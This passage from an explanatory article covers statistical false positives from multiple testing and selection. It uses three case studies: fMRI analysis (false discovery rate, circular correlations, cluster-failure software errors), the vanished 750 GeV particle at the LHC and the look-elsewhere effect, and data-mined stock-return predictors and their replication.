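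The limits come from an estimate of the share of false positives. If all ten tests were noise, a cutoff of 0.020 would let through 10 × 0.020 = 0.2 false positives on average. Four results passed that cutoff, so the estimated share is 0.2/4, or 5%. In general, kq/m is the cutoff at which this estimate equals q. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation.

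For the salmon, a cutoff of 0.001 gives about eight expected false positives. Since 16 voxels passed that cutoff, an estimated half of them were false positives. That is twice the relaxed limit of 25%, and no stricter cutoff met the limit either.

Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain at or below 5%, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the average share of false positives among the findings at or below 5%. With Benjamini–Hochberg, some 50 of 1,000 reported voxels could be false, and the procedure doesn't identify which. But it detects more real effects than Bonferroni because its cutoff loosens as strong results accumulate. If the brain contains no real effect, the two guarantees are equivalent. Every finding is then false, so the false share is 100% if Benjamini–Hochberg reports anything and counts as zero if it doesn't. The average can stay at or below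 5% only if the procedure reports nothing at least 95% of the time.

### Choosing voxels by the answer

Correction limits how many noise voxels pass a threshold, but it doesn't make the measurements in the surviving voxels accurate. According to The Psychologist, Naomi Eisenberger and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 between how rejected people felt and activity in their anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain. Many studies of emotion and personality reported correlations above 0.8.

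*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) argued that such correlations were higher than the measurements allowed. A measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of the same measurement. Measurement error limits the expected correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a brain measure has 0.7, their expected correlation is at most about 0.75, even if the underlying traits are perfectly correlated.

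Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles to find out where the high values came from. They concluded that many of these researchers had correlated every voxel with the questionnaire, kept the voxels above a threshold and reported the correlation for those same voxels. This is circular selection, also known as "voodoo correlations" after an earlier title of Vul and colleagues' paper. A voxel can pass the threshold because its true correlation is high or because noise raised the measured one, and the reported figure includes that noise.

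This exaggeration is large in small studies. With 16 people, a correlation must reach 0.74 to have a two-sided p-value of 0.001. Every voxel that passes this threshold has a measured correlation of at least 0.74, whether its true correlation is 0.5 or zero. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the exaggeration worse. A Bonferroni correction for 50,000 voxels lowers the p-value threshold to 0.000001, which raises the smallest correlation that passes to about 0.91.

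Some researchers replied that their findings were sound because they had corrected for multiple comparisons. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) also disputes that the analyses had two steps. It argues that a whole-brain regression is a valid single test that identifies voxels with reliable correlations, and that the survey mistook plotting those voxels for a second analysis. This is a good defence of the claim that a correlation exists, but not of the correlation's size, which made the studies so striking and suggested uses in diagnosis.

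*Big Correlations in Little Studies* (2009) accepts that the correlations were grossly inflated, but attributes this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. The arithmetic supports a large role for sample size. With 100 people, a correlation of only 0.32 reaches p = 0.001, so moderate effects can pass without much help from noise. Researchers can avoid the bias even in a small study by measuring the correlation in held-out data. The estimate will still be imprecise, but the search will not have inflated it.

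### A correction with the wrong null model

Other studies did correct for multiple comparisons, but with a method that relied on false assumptions about noise. The method tests whole clusters of voxels, which makes use of the correlation between neighbours. The analyst first applies a loose threshold to each voxel, often 0.01 or 0.001, and forms clusters from adjacent voxels that pass. A cluster counts as significant if noise alone would produce one that large, anywhere in the brain, in fewer than 5% of studies. The three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, derived the required size from a mathematical model of the noise.

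Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested that model in *Cluster failure* (2016). Their null data were real scans of healthy people at rest, collected in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu. They invented task timetables, drew random groups of people and analyzed each group as if its members had done the tasks. They ran three million analyses. Since nobody had done a task, any significant result was a false positive, and a sound method would produce false positives in about 5% of analyses.

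Tests of single voxels stayed within that limit, but tests of clusters often did not. Comparisons of two groups from Beijing (20 people in total), with a voxel threshold of 0.01 and 8 mm of smoothing, gave false-positive rates of 13% to 20% for SPM, 14% to 18% for one of FSL's methods and 23% to 31% for AFNI. The highest rate overall was 70%, for groups of 40 people from Oulu analyzed in FSL with less smoothing. *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2017) concedes that the researchers' emphasis on this figure gave too pessimistic a view. A voxel threshold of 0.001 worked much better, though the rate was still usually above 5%.

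An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), also tested the informal rule of p < 0.001 and at least ten adjacent voxels. With most of the software, noise passed this rule in 50% to 90% of analyses.

The model's main fault was the assumption that the correlation between two voxels falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve, which drops quickly to almost nothing. In real scans the correlation has a longer tail, so noise forms large clusters more often than the model predicts. A threshold of 0.01 produces larger clusters than 0.001 does, and so depends more on the tail, where the model is inaccurate. The model also wrongly assumed that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain.

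A stricter significance level does little to fix this. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) lowered the permitted error rate for clusters from 5% to 1%, which should have cut false positives by 80%, but they fell by only about 30%.

A permutation test avoids both assumptions, because it shuffles people between the groups and takes the smoothness of the noise from the scans. Its false positive rate was about 5% in every comparison of two groups. A study with only one group has no labels to shuffle, so the test flips the sign of each person's result at random, and this sometimes gave too many false positives. In the 2018 study, researchers traced much of the problem to signals from large veins, which happened to line up with the invented timetables in many people. After they removed these signals and tested for effects in both directions, the rates fell to about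 5%, although the Oulu data needed specially trained cleaning software.

Critics had objected that the invented tasks were unrealistic, or that people might really show similar activity at the same moments of a scan. Eklund and colleagues therefore repeated the analyses with two invented tasks and a different random timetable for each person. The false-positive rates were no lower.

### How many studies were affected?

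The 2016 paper originally said that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", as Discover Magazine's *Cluster Failure* reports, and headlines cast doubt on the entire field. But 40,000 was roughly the number of all fMRI papers. Nichols regretted the number in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post on the blog of his research group, NISOx, and made a rough estimate of how many papers were affected. About 80% of the papers had original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple comparisons, 79% of those tested clusters, and 24% of those used a voxel threshold of 0.01 or looser. Multiplying these gives about 3,600 papers. The journal at first declined to print a correction because the facts in the paper were right, but later agreed. The 2018 estimate was about 2,500 out of 23,000.

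Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple comparisons. The problem shown by the salmon scan therefore affected more papers than the faulty cluster tests did. News reports emphasized a bug in AFNI, but fixing it only reduced the false-positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% in one example.

An affected paper may still be right. A large cluster with a very small p-value may well survive a better analysis, but one that only just passed deserves little confidence. To estimate how small the p-value should be, Dan Kessler and colleagues reanalyzed data from real tasks. At the 0.01 voxel threshold, clusters with a reported p-value below 0.00001 held up when they controlled the false discovery rate. Eklund and colleagues warn that this cutoff depends on the software, the smoothing and the number of people, and they recommend reanalyzing the original data. That is impossible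 for most older studies because nobody archived the data.

### Current practice

Correction is now routinely expected, and all three packages offer permutation tests. Taylor and colleagues give a voxel threshold of 0.001 with a cluster correction as their example of the conventional style. A 2026 study, *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease*, follows this convention, using AFNI's newer noise model, which has the longer tail. Some researchers also restrict the search in advance. *Acute aerobic exercise intensity does not modulate pain* (2025) used preregistered brain regions of interest, corrected for the search within those regions and across the whole brain, and released its data and code. Some studies still use looser thresholds. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery*, from September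 2026, starts with 0.005 per voxel, then controls the false discovery rate among clusters.

Taylor and colleagues propose that brain maps of corrected results outline the significant regions and show the others fading according to their strength. A standard map hides everything below the threshold, which makes weak effects look absent and makes the picture unstable. In one data set of 47 people, removing one person could reduce the number of clusters by 25% or increase it by 18%. With the fainter regions visible, readers could see whether a cluster belongs to a plausible pattern or is surrounded by noise, as in the second fish. The fainter regions would still need testing on new data, since a reader who picks out an interesting one has searched the whole brain again.

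## A particle that vanished at the Large Hadron Collider

By 2015, particle physicists routinely corrected for the size of a search. That December, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, both reported more photon pairs than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on the particle that might have caused the excess. By August 2016, new data had shown that there was no such particle.

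The LHC collides protons, and two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, independently record the results. Some collisions produce two photons. Physicists use the photons' energies and directions to calculate the mass a single particle would need to decay into that pair. They give the mass in GeV (a proton is just under 1 GeV). Ordinary processes produce photon pairs at every mass, in numbers that fall smoothly as the mass rises, and a new particle would add a bump at its own mass. Analysts therefore test each mass in turn for a bump on the smooth background.

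### One mass or every mass

Physicists convert p-values into standard deviations (σ) using one tail of the bell curve, so a 3σ excess has a p-value of about 1 in 740 and a 5σ excess about 1 in 3.5 million. A bump's local significance is based on the chance that background alone would produce an excess at least that large at one particular mass and width. Its global significance is based on the chance of such an excess at any mass and width in the search. Global significance is lower because of the look-elsewhere effect, and the trial factor is the global probability divided by the local one.

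The figures below come from the ATLAS Collaboration's *Search for resonances in diphoton events* (2016) and the CMS Collaboration's *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016). Both collaborations looked for particles of spin 0, like the Higgs boson, and spin 2, like the hypothetical graviton. The trial factors are approximate because they come from rounded significances.

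| Search | Masses (GeV) | Local | Global | Trial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, spin 0 | 200–2,000 | 3.9σ | 2.1σ | 370 |
| ATLAS, spin 2 | 500–2,000 | 3.8σ | 2.1σ | 250 |
| CMS, both spins | 500–4,000 | 3.4σ | 1.6σ | 160 |

In the ATLAS spin-0 search, background alone would produce an excess this large at one particular mass and width about once in 21,000 experiments, but it would produce one somewhere in the search range about once in 56. ATLAS estimated the second figure by simulating many data sets that contained only background, running the full search on each and recording the smallest p-value.

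### The Gross–Vitells correction

Simulation is slow for strong signals because confirming a 5σ result takes around ten million simulated experiments. The Bonferroni correction doesn't suit the problem either. Mass is continuous, so there is no definite number of tests, and neighbouring masses share much of the same noise, as neighbouring voxels do in a brain scan. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) proposed a faster method based on a theorem by the statistician R. B. Davies.

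For each mass m, the analyst calculates q(m), which measures how much better the data fit with a bump at m than without one. It is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the size of the bump is the only thing adjusted at each mass, the square root of q is the local significance, so q = 16 means 4σ. Plotted against mass, q(m) is a curve with hills and valleys. If the highest hill reaches c, the global p-value is at most

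P(χ²₁ > c) + ⟨N(c₀)⟩ · e^(−(c − c₀)/2).

A curve that exceeds c somewhere must either start above c at the lowest mass or rise through c at a higher mass. The probability that it starts above c is the local p-value, P(χ²₁ > c), where χ²₁ is the square of a standard normal variable. The rest of the formula is the average number of times the curve rises through c in data with no signal. These crossings are too rare to count directly, so the analyst chooses a much lower level, c₀, and counts crossings there in a small set of background-only simulations. The average number per simulation is ⟨N(c₀)⟩, and the exponential scales it down to the average expected at c.

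The average number of crossings can't be smaller than the chance of at least one, so the formula gives an upper limit. For large c the two are almost equal. A hill counts as one crossing however many neighbouring masses it covers, so the method needs no list of independent tests. If a search fits separate signal sizes in s decay channels, χ²₁ becomes χ²ₛ and the crossing term is multiplied by (c/c₀)^((s−1)/2).

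Gross and Vitells tried this on an artificial mass range from 0 to 120. In 100 simulations, the curve rose through c₀ = 0.5 an average of 4.34 times. For a 4σ bump, the local p-value is 0.00006 and the crossing term is 4.34 × e^(−7.75), or 0.0019, so the trial factor is about 30. (These p-values count dips as well as bumps. Counting only bumps halves both terms and leaves the trial factor unchanged.)

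The range behaves like only 5.58 independent regions, but the trial factor is larger because the search also shifts the mass within each region to maximize the bump's significance. The trial factor grows roughly in proportion to the local significance, reaching about 37 for a 5σ bump. Dividing α by the number of independent regions would therefore correct too little.

CMS applied the method to the 750 GeV bump by counting crossings in the real data, then used simulations to account for the different widths and spins. A guessed trial factor can be badly wrong. Other physicists used a trial factor of 5 when they claimed evidence for a particle near 151 GeV, but *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) calculated a factor of about 12 with simulations and the Gross–Vitells method.

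### What the trial factor left out

The trial factor covers masses, widths and sometimes spins, but not every choice in the analysis. CMS limited these choices by fixing its selection rules before looking at the masses in the search region. Both experiments also had to choose a formula for the smooth background. When Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016) replaced ATLAS's formula with a more flexible one in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation*, the local significance fell from 3.9σ to 2σ. ATLAS had reasons for the simpler formula, since its tests showed no need for extra parameters and a separate method based on theoretical calculations predicted almost the same background near 750 GeV.

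The trial factor also doesn't account for any other search at the LHC. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, point out that "elsewhere" could mean one graph to a graduate student and every analysis at the laboratory to its director. By convention, physicists correct only for the range of their own search, but broader corrections are possible. A general search at CDF, an experiment at the earlier Tevatron collider, scanned 5,036 mass distributions and calibrated the best result by running the whole procedure on simulated background. Searches with machine learning are harder to correct because a flexible model can fit a fluctuation anywhere in the data. The Gross–Vitells formula doesn't generally apply to such models, and a full simulation may require retraining the model on every simulated data set.

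Many theorists thought the global figures understated the evidence for the bump because two detectors had seen it. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015), written when the preliminary local figures were 3.6σ and 2.6σ, already called the combined result "strong evidence for new physics". The physicist Matthew Buckley counted more than 350 papers with "diphoton" or "750" in the title and estimated the total at over 500. *After the hangover* (2016), a post on the physics blog Résonaances, defends this response on the grounds that the combined local significance had reached 4.4σ, photon pairs are among the simplest things to measure, and plausible models fitted the data easily.

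*What Makes A Discovery* (Hooper, 2023) shows how strong the case could look. If ATLAS found the bump and CMS only confirmed it at the same mass, only ATLAS needs a correction for searching everywhere. Multiplying ATLAS's global p-value by CMS's local one gives about 5 in a million. But this calculation uses the width at which each experiment's signal was strongest, and those widths differed. ATLAS's bump was about 45 GeV wide, while CMS's was strongest for a very narrow particle and fell to 2.3σ at a width similar to ATLAS's. Using 2.3σ for CMS raises the product to about 2 in 10,000.

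To account for the many thousands of other searches at the LHC, Hooper then multiplies by an illustrative factor of 10,000, which raises 5 in a million to about 5%. Multiplying 2 in 10,000 by the same factor gives an average of about two such coincidences. The factor is only a guess, but it explains why even enthusiasts put the chance of a new particle no higher than 50%.

### The 2016 data

The collider was still running, so physicists could look for the bump in new data at a mass they already knew. *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016) reported that both experiments had announced its disappearance at the Chicago conference. In the CMS Collaboration's *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016), adding the new data to those of 2015 reduced the local significance at 750 GeV from 2.9σ to 0.8σ. When data from 2012 were included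 in both calculations, it fell from 3.4σ to 1.9σ.

The ATLAS Collaboration's *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states* (2017) used the full 2016 data, about ten times as much as in 2015. Improved photon measurements had already cut the 2015 excess from 3.9σ to 3.3σ. The significance of a real signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a particle produced at the rate the 2015 excess suggested should have appeared at about 10σ. The largest excess between 700 and 800 GeV in the 2016 data was 1.8σ. With both years combined, the largest excess anywhere in the spin-0 search was 2.6σ, smaller than the largest excess in a typical simulation with no new particle.

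Similar bumps keep appearing. *Search for boosted diphoton resonances* (2022) reports an excess in an ATLAS search at 19.4 GeV, with a local significance of 3.1σ and a global significance of 1.5σ. ATLAS reported no significant deviation.

### Why the Higgs boson was different

Physicists also found the Higgs boson by searching over many masses. When ATLAS and CMS announced it in 2012, their local significances were 5.0σ and 4.9σ, which rose to 5.9σ and 5.0σ in the published papers. Grosso and colleagues report that ATLAS still had 5.1σ after correcting for the search over all masses from 110 to 600 GeV, with a trial factor of about 100. Even the trial factor of 370 from the 750 GeV search would have left nearly 5σ.

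The correction depended somewhat on the range of masses chosen. Grosso and colleagues recommend including masses below 114.4 GeV, even though an earlier collider had excluded a Higgs boson there at 95% confidence, because most physicists would still have claimed a discovery if a strong signal had appeared in that range.

Two detectors saw both the Higgs bump and the 750 GeV bump, but each had strong evidence on its own only for the Higgs. The Higgs also appeared at the same mass in different decay channels, including photon pairs and groups of four electrons or muons, while the 750 GeV bump appeared only in photon pairs.

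The Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, predicted how often a Higgs boson of any mass should appear and how often it should decay in each way, or channel. Physicists could therefore combine the channels in a single fit, so they did not need to correct for picking the best one. The measured rates roughly matched the predictions. No established theory predicted a particle at 750 GeV, so theorists could adjust its properties to fit the bump.

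Tommaso Dorigo, a member of CMS, told Commissariat that the 750 GeV bump resembled the first signs of the Higgs in photon pairs in 2011. The Higgs signal then grew as more data arrived. Hooper adds that physicists had expected to find the Higgs, so they reasonably required less evidence for it than for an unexpected particle.

### The five-sigma rule

Particle physicists usually reserve the word "discovery" for results of at least 5σ. Lyons (2013) notes in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* that journals are very reluctant to print the word for anything weaker. *Higgs in a box* (2022) warns that the p-value of such a result is not the probability that the null model is true.

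The 5σ rule grew out of searches for new particles in the 1960s, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013). Physicists were examining many graphs for bumps at unpredicted masses, and rough estimates of the number of trials led to the advice to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". The rule has never been completely rigid. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* describes how the two Tevatron collaborations declined to claim the discovery of the top quark when their p-values were around 1 in 1,000. With about twice as much data, they claimed it with p-values of 1 and 2 in a million, slightly short of 5σ.

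The high threshold is still useful because some searches go uncounted. If a laboratory runs 1,000 searches with a trial factor of 100 each, a local threshold of 4σ would produce about three false discoveries on average. At 5σ, the average would be 0.03. A high threshold also helps when physicists underestimate their measurement errors. If the true uncertainty is twice the stated one, a 5σ result is really 2.5σ.

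The main objection is that one threshold can't suit every claim. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) argues that a claim that particles travel faster than light should require stronger evidence than a less surprising result. It also suggests that once physicists have properly accounted for the look-elsewhere effect, a reasonable person would start to believe in an effect at closer to 3σ. This is hard to apply because there is no agreement on how many other places a signal could have appeared should be counted in the correction.

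A 5σ threshold also does not protect against a large mistake in the measurement. The DAMA collaboration has reported a yearly cycle in its detector's signal at 8.9σ and attributes it to dark matter. No plausible trial factor could explain away a result that strong, but other experiments have found no dark matter particles, and few physicists believe that DAMA has detected them.

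## Predictors of the stock market

Finance researchers search the same few decades of prices for predictors of returns, and most publish only the searches that succeed. They cannot rerun the stock market to check a result, whereas physicists settled the question of the 750 GeV bump by running the collider for another year.

### Freedman's paradox

David Freedman showed in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983) that one round of selection can make noise look like a discovery. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, then treated one column as the target and the other 50 as predictors. A regression finds the weighted sum of the predictors that comes closest to the target, and its R² is the share of the target's variation that the fit reproduces. Freedman ran a regression on all 50 predictors, kept those with a p-value below 0.25, and ran a second regression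 on the same data using only those.

| | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | 50 | 15 |
| R² | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Overall p-value | 0.53 | 0.0005 |
| Predictors significant at 25% | 15 | 14 |
| Predictors significant at 5% | 1 | 6 |

The first R² is high because even a useless predictor fits some of the variation by chance. With p noise predictors and n observations, R² averages roughly p/n, as Peng Ding explains in his textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). The F test behind the overall p-value accounts for this, so the first fit correctly shows nothing unusual.

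Screening then discards the predictors that explained least. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the quarter that pass account for about 72% of the variation that all 50 explained, so R² falls only to about 0.36. The second F test compares this with the R² of about 0.15 that 15 predictors named in advance would reach by chance. But screening selected one of the best-fitting sets among the 2.25 trillion ways to choose 15 predictors from 50.

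The individual predictors also look more significant after the second fit. As in Fan, Guo and Hao's simulations, the selected noise predictors make the noise estimate too low. Here the estimate falls by about a quarter between the two fits, so the p-values shrink and some predictors that had narrowly missed significance at the 5% level now reach it.

Freedman's example was typical. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The overall p-value averaged 0.50 before screening and 0.011 after it. R² after screening averaged 0.31, somewhat below the roughly 0.37 in Ding's repeat.

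Confidence intervals fail in the same way. In *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010) generated 40 observations of 20 noise predictors and used a standard stepwise procedure to choose among them. The 95% intervals for the chosen predictors contained the true value of zero only 41.9% of the time. With a 5% threshold for selection, the intervals would never contain zero, because a predictor passes that threshold only if its interval excludes zero. Selection also exaggerates real effects, as it did in the brain-scan studies. When one predictor had a true coefficient of 0.05, its average estimate in the models that included it was 0.168.

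### Butter in Bangladesh

Leinweber (1995), in *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, made fun of the problem by searching a United Nations database covering 140 countries for anything that matched the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1983 to 1993. Butter production in Bangladesh had an R² of 0.75. Adding US butter and cheese raised it to 0.95, and adding the sheep populations of both countries raised it to 0.99.

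Leinweber doesn't give the number of series in the database. If each country had 100, there would be 14,000. With 11 annual figures, a column of independent random numbers reaches an R² of 0.75 about once in 1,800 tries, so about eight of the 14,000 would match the index as well as butter did. The later additions made a good fit easier to get by chance, since three columns of random numbers explain 30% of the variation in 11 figures on average.

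He also fitted the ten closing prices from 1983 to 1992 perfectly with a ten-coefficient polynomial that used only the date. It predicted that the index would end 1993 at minus 64,311, but the actual value was about 445.

### Correlation between series that wander

Butter was also easier to match to the index because Leinweber was fitting the index's level, which mostly rose. Two series that both rise will correlate even if nobody has searched for a match. Correlation measures whether two series tend to be above or below their own averages at the same time, and two rising series both start below their averages and end above them.

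In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule described a spurious correlation between the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of 0.95. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) quotes his view that a causal reading of such a correlation is "simply sheer nonsense".

Two series can appear related by chance even without steady trends. A random walk adds a new random step to its previous value each period, so one large step affects every later value, and the walk can stay on one side of its average for a long time. Two independent walks therefore have only a few separate stretches to compare, however many observations they contain. Longer walks don't help, because a walk of 10,000 steps looks much like one of 1,000 when plotted at the same size.

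Zhu and Xie (2026) report in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* that the correlation between two long independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49. For 1,000 pairs of independent observations, it would be about 0.03. They also prove that the problem persists with distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. Distance correlation averaged 0.500 across simulated pairs of 5,000-step walks, compared with 0.025 for the individual steps.

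The usual permutation test makes the problem worse because shuffling the dates of one walk destroys its long excursions. The test then compares the original walk with series that jump about at random instead of wandering. Zhu and Xie prove that the probability that the test finds a link between two independent walks approaches one as the walks get longer.

Comparing changes instead of levels works better. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that correlations between unrelated series are also much more reliable when each series keeps returning to a fixed average. They settle around zero as data accumulate, though sometimes slowly. If each series keeps 90% of its deviation from one observation to the next, 100 observations are worth only about ten independent ones. In *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues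 (2026) recommend first checking that neither series drifts, then measuring how far a computer can compress each one. Smooth, compressible curves match by chance much more often than jagged ones, so a high correlation between two smooth curves is weaker evidence of a real relationship.

### Hundreds of published predictors

Most academic studies try to predict returns, which are changes in price, so they avoid the worst of this problem. Their main difficulty is the number of searches researchers run. In a typical study, researchers rank stocks each month by some characteristic, such as a company's book value relative to its share price. They calculate the return from buying the highest-ranked stocks and selling the lowest-ranked ones short, which is a bet that their prices will fall. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and by convention a value above 1.96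 is significant at the 5% level.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 predictors of stock returns in the literature. A Bonferroni correction for 316 tests would raise the t-statistic needed for significance at the 5% level from 1.96 to 3.78. But 316 is only the number of successes, and nobody knows how many characteristics researchers tried and abandoned. Harvey, Liu and Zhu used a statistical model to account for unpublished tests, and also applied more lenient methods that control the false discovery rate. They proposed that a new predictor should have a t-statistic of at least 3.0, and concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are "likely false".

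### Separating luck from trading

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff tracked 97 published predictors over three periods: the original sample, the gap between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the original sample, returns were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication.

Between the end of the original sample and publication, the predictor can be tested on new data while few investors know about it. The 26% fall in returns over this period therefore mostly reflects statistical bias, since researchers had picked the predictor partly because chance raised its returns in their sample. McLean and Pontiff treat the fall as an upper limit on the bias, because some investors may trade on a working paper before a journal publishes it.

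Publication can't change how lucky the original sample was, so the same bias should not cause a second fall in returns. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it, which pushed up the prices of the favoured stocks and left less to gain. Predictors that relied on risky or hard-to-trade stocks kept higher returns after publication, which supports this explanation because traders have the most difficulty correcting mispricing in those stocks.

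### Two corrections for the best of many strategies

An investor who wants to use a strategy now can't wait for ten years of new data. Leinweber suggested building a second model from random data with the same procedure and comparing the two. He added that the random data may need to preserve features of the real series, such as correlation between successive values. Halbert White's *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000) turns a similar idea into a formal test:

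1. Record how far each strategy beat a benchmark, such as holding the market, in every period. Find the strategy with the highest average.
2. Create an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random, with repetition. Use the same blocks for every strategy, which preserves the correlations between strategies and most of those between neighbouring periods.
3. Calculate each strategy's average in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. This removes any real advantage and leaves only chance variation.
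4. Record the largest result among all the strategies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest result is at least as high as the real winner's average.

Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) applied White's Reality Check, a test that adjusts for the number of rules tried, to 7,846 trading rules and 90 years of the Dow Jones index, up to 1986. The best rule passed but did not repeat its success over the next ten years. Markets may have changed. The list of rules may also have been too short for the test to adjust fully, since traders had been trying rules for a century and the ones that failed were mostly forgotten.

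The Reality Check needs the full record of every strategy. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, needs only the winner's returns, the number of strategies tried and how much their results varied. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The first step is to estimate the best ratio that N independent, worthless strategies would produce:

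SR₀ ≈ s × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The second step compares the winner's ratio, SR, with this value:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

T is the number of periods, and both ratios are per period. The square root in the denominator uses the returns' skewness, g₃, and kurtosis, g₄, to adjust for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Φ converts the result into a probability, and users usually look for at least 95%.

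Suppose an analyst tests 100 independent strategies on five years of daily returns, and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. If it were the only strategy tested, its p-value would be about 0.0004. But over five years, the annual ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The bracket in the first formula is 2.53 for 100 strategies, so the best of 100 worthless strategies should have a ratio of about 1.13. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is then about 79%, well short of 95%.

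If the strategies are equally volatile, a Reality Check on the same data would give a p-value of about 0.04, which just passes at the 5% level. The results differ because the deflated Sharpe ratio sets a harder standard. The Reality Check tests whether a set of worthless strategies could produce such a good winner, while the deflated Sharpe ratio tests whether the winner's true ratio is higher than the level expected from luck alone.

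Neither the deflated Sharpe ratio nor the Reality Check can correct for strategies that the analyst has forgotten or hidden. If the analyst had really tried 1,000 strategies, the expected best Sharpe ratio would be 1.46, the deflated Sharpe ratio would fall to about 54%, and the Reality Check p-value would rise to about 0.33. Held-out data have a similar weakness. Leinweber warns that analysts are mining the held-out data each time they go back to it, and machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they reuse a test set.

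### Do the published predictors replicate?

Several large studies have retested the published predictors, with very different results. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, found that 65% of 452 predictors had t-statistics below 1.96. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, reproduced 98% of the 161 predictors with clear original evidence. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, put the replication rate for US predictors at 82%.

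Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a replication. Hou, Xue and Zhang gave little weight to the smallest companies, which make up about 60% of US stocks but only 3% of the market's value. Many predictors work mainly among those companies. Hou, Xue and Zhang also tested variants that no paper had claimed were significant. Their method is a fair test of whether a large investor could use a predictor, but a failure doesn't make the original result a false positive.

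Chen and Zimmermann stayed close to each original paper's method. Their result is good evidence against coding errors and invented data, but it can't rule out a lucky search, because a spurious pattern will also reappear in the data where it was first found.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen adjusted returns for the market's own movements and estimated all 153 of their predictors together. Their model pulls each estimate towards zero and towards the estimates for related predictors. While a Bonferroni correction makes each predictor less convincing as more are tested, this model makes a predictor more convincing when a related one also works. That is reasonable if the two capture the same economic effect, but less so if both benefited from the same luck in the same years. Data from 93 countries help to separate these explanations, and most of the predictors also worked outside the United States.

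Chance is also unlikely to explain the strongest results. In *The Limits of p-Hacking* (2021), Andrew Chen supposed that every published predictor was spurious and calculated how much searching that would have required. Dozens have t-statistics above 6, which noise produces about twice in a billion tests. Even 10,000 researchers trying eight predictors a day would need hundreds of years to find that many by chance. Chen and Zimmermann's review, *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), adds that the 207 predictors in their data are only weakly correlated, so they are not all variants of a few chance findings. It estimates that publication bias accounts for 10% to 15% of the original return on average, well below McLean and Pontiff's upper limit.

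In *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022), Chen argues that Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own estimates do not support their conclusion that most claimed findings are likely false. Requiring a t-statistic above 3.0 can keep the share of false positives among the accepted predictors very low. Predictors with t-statistics between 2 and 3 are less certain, but most of them could still be real.

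The most direct test compares published research with a search that used no theory. For *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022), Chen, Zimmermann and Alejandro Lopez-Lira took 200 published predictors and, for each one, searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones with t-statistics above 2.0 over the same years. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns on average, and the ratios found by the search kept about as much. They would have kept nothing on average if they had predicted returns only by chance, so some of the patterns were real.

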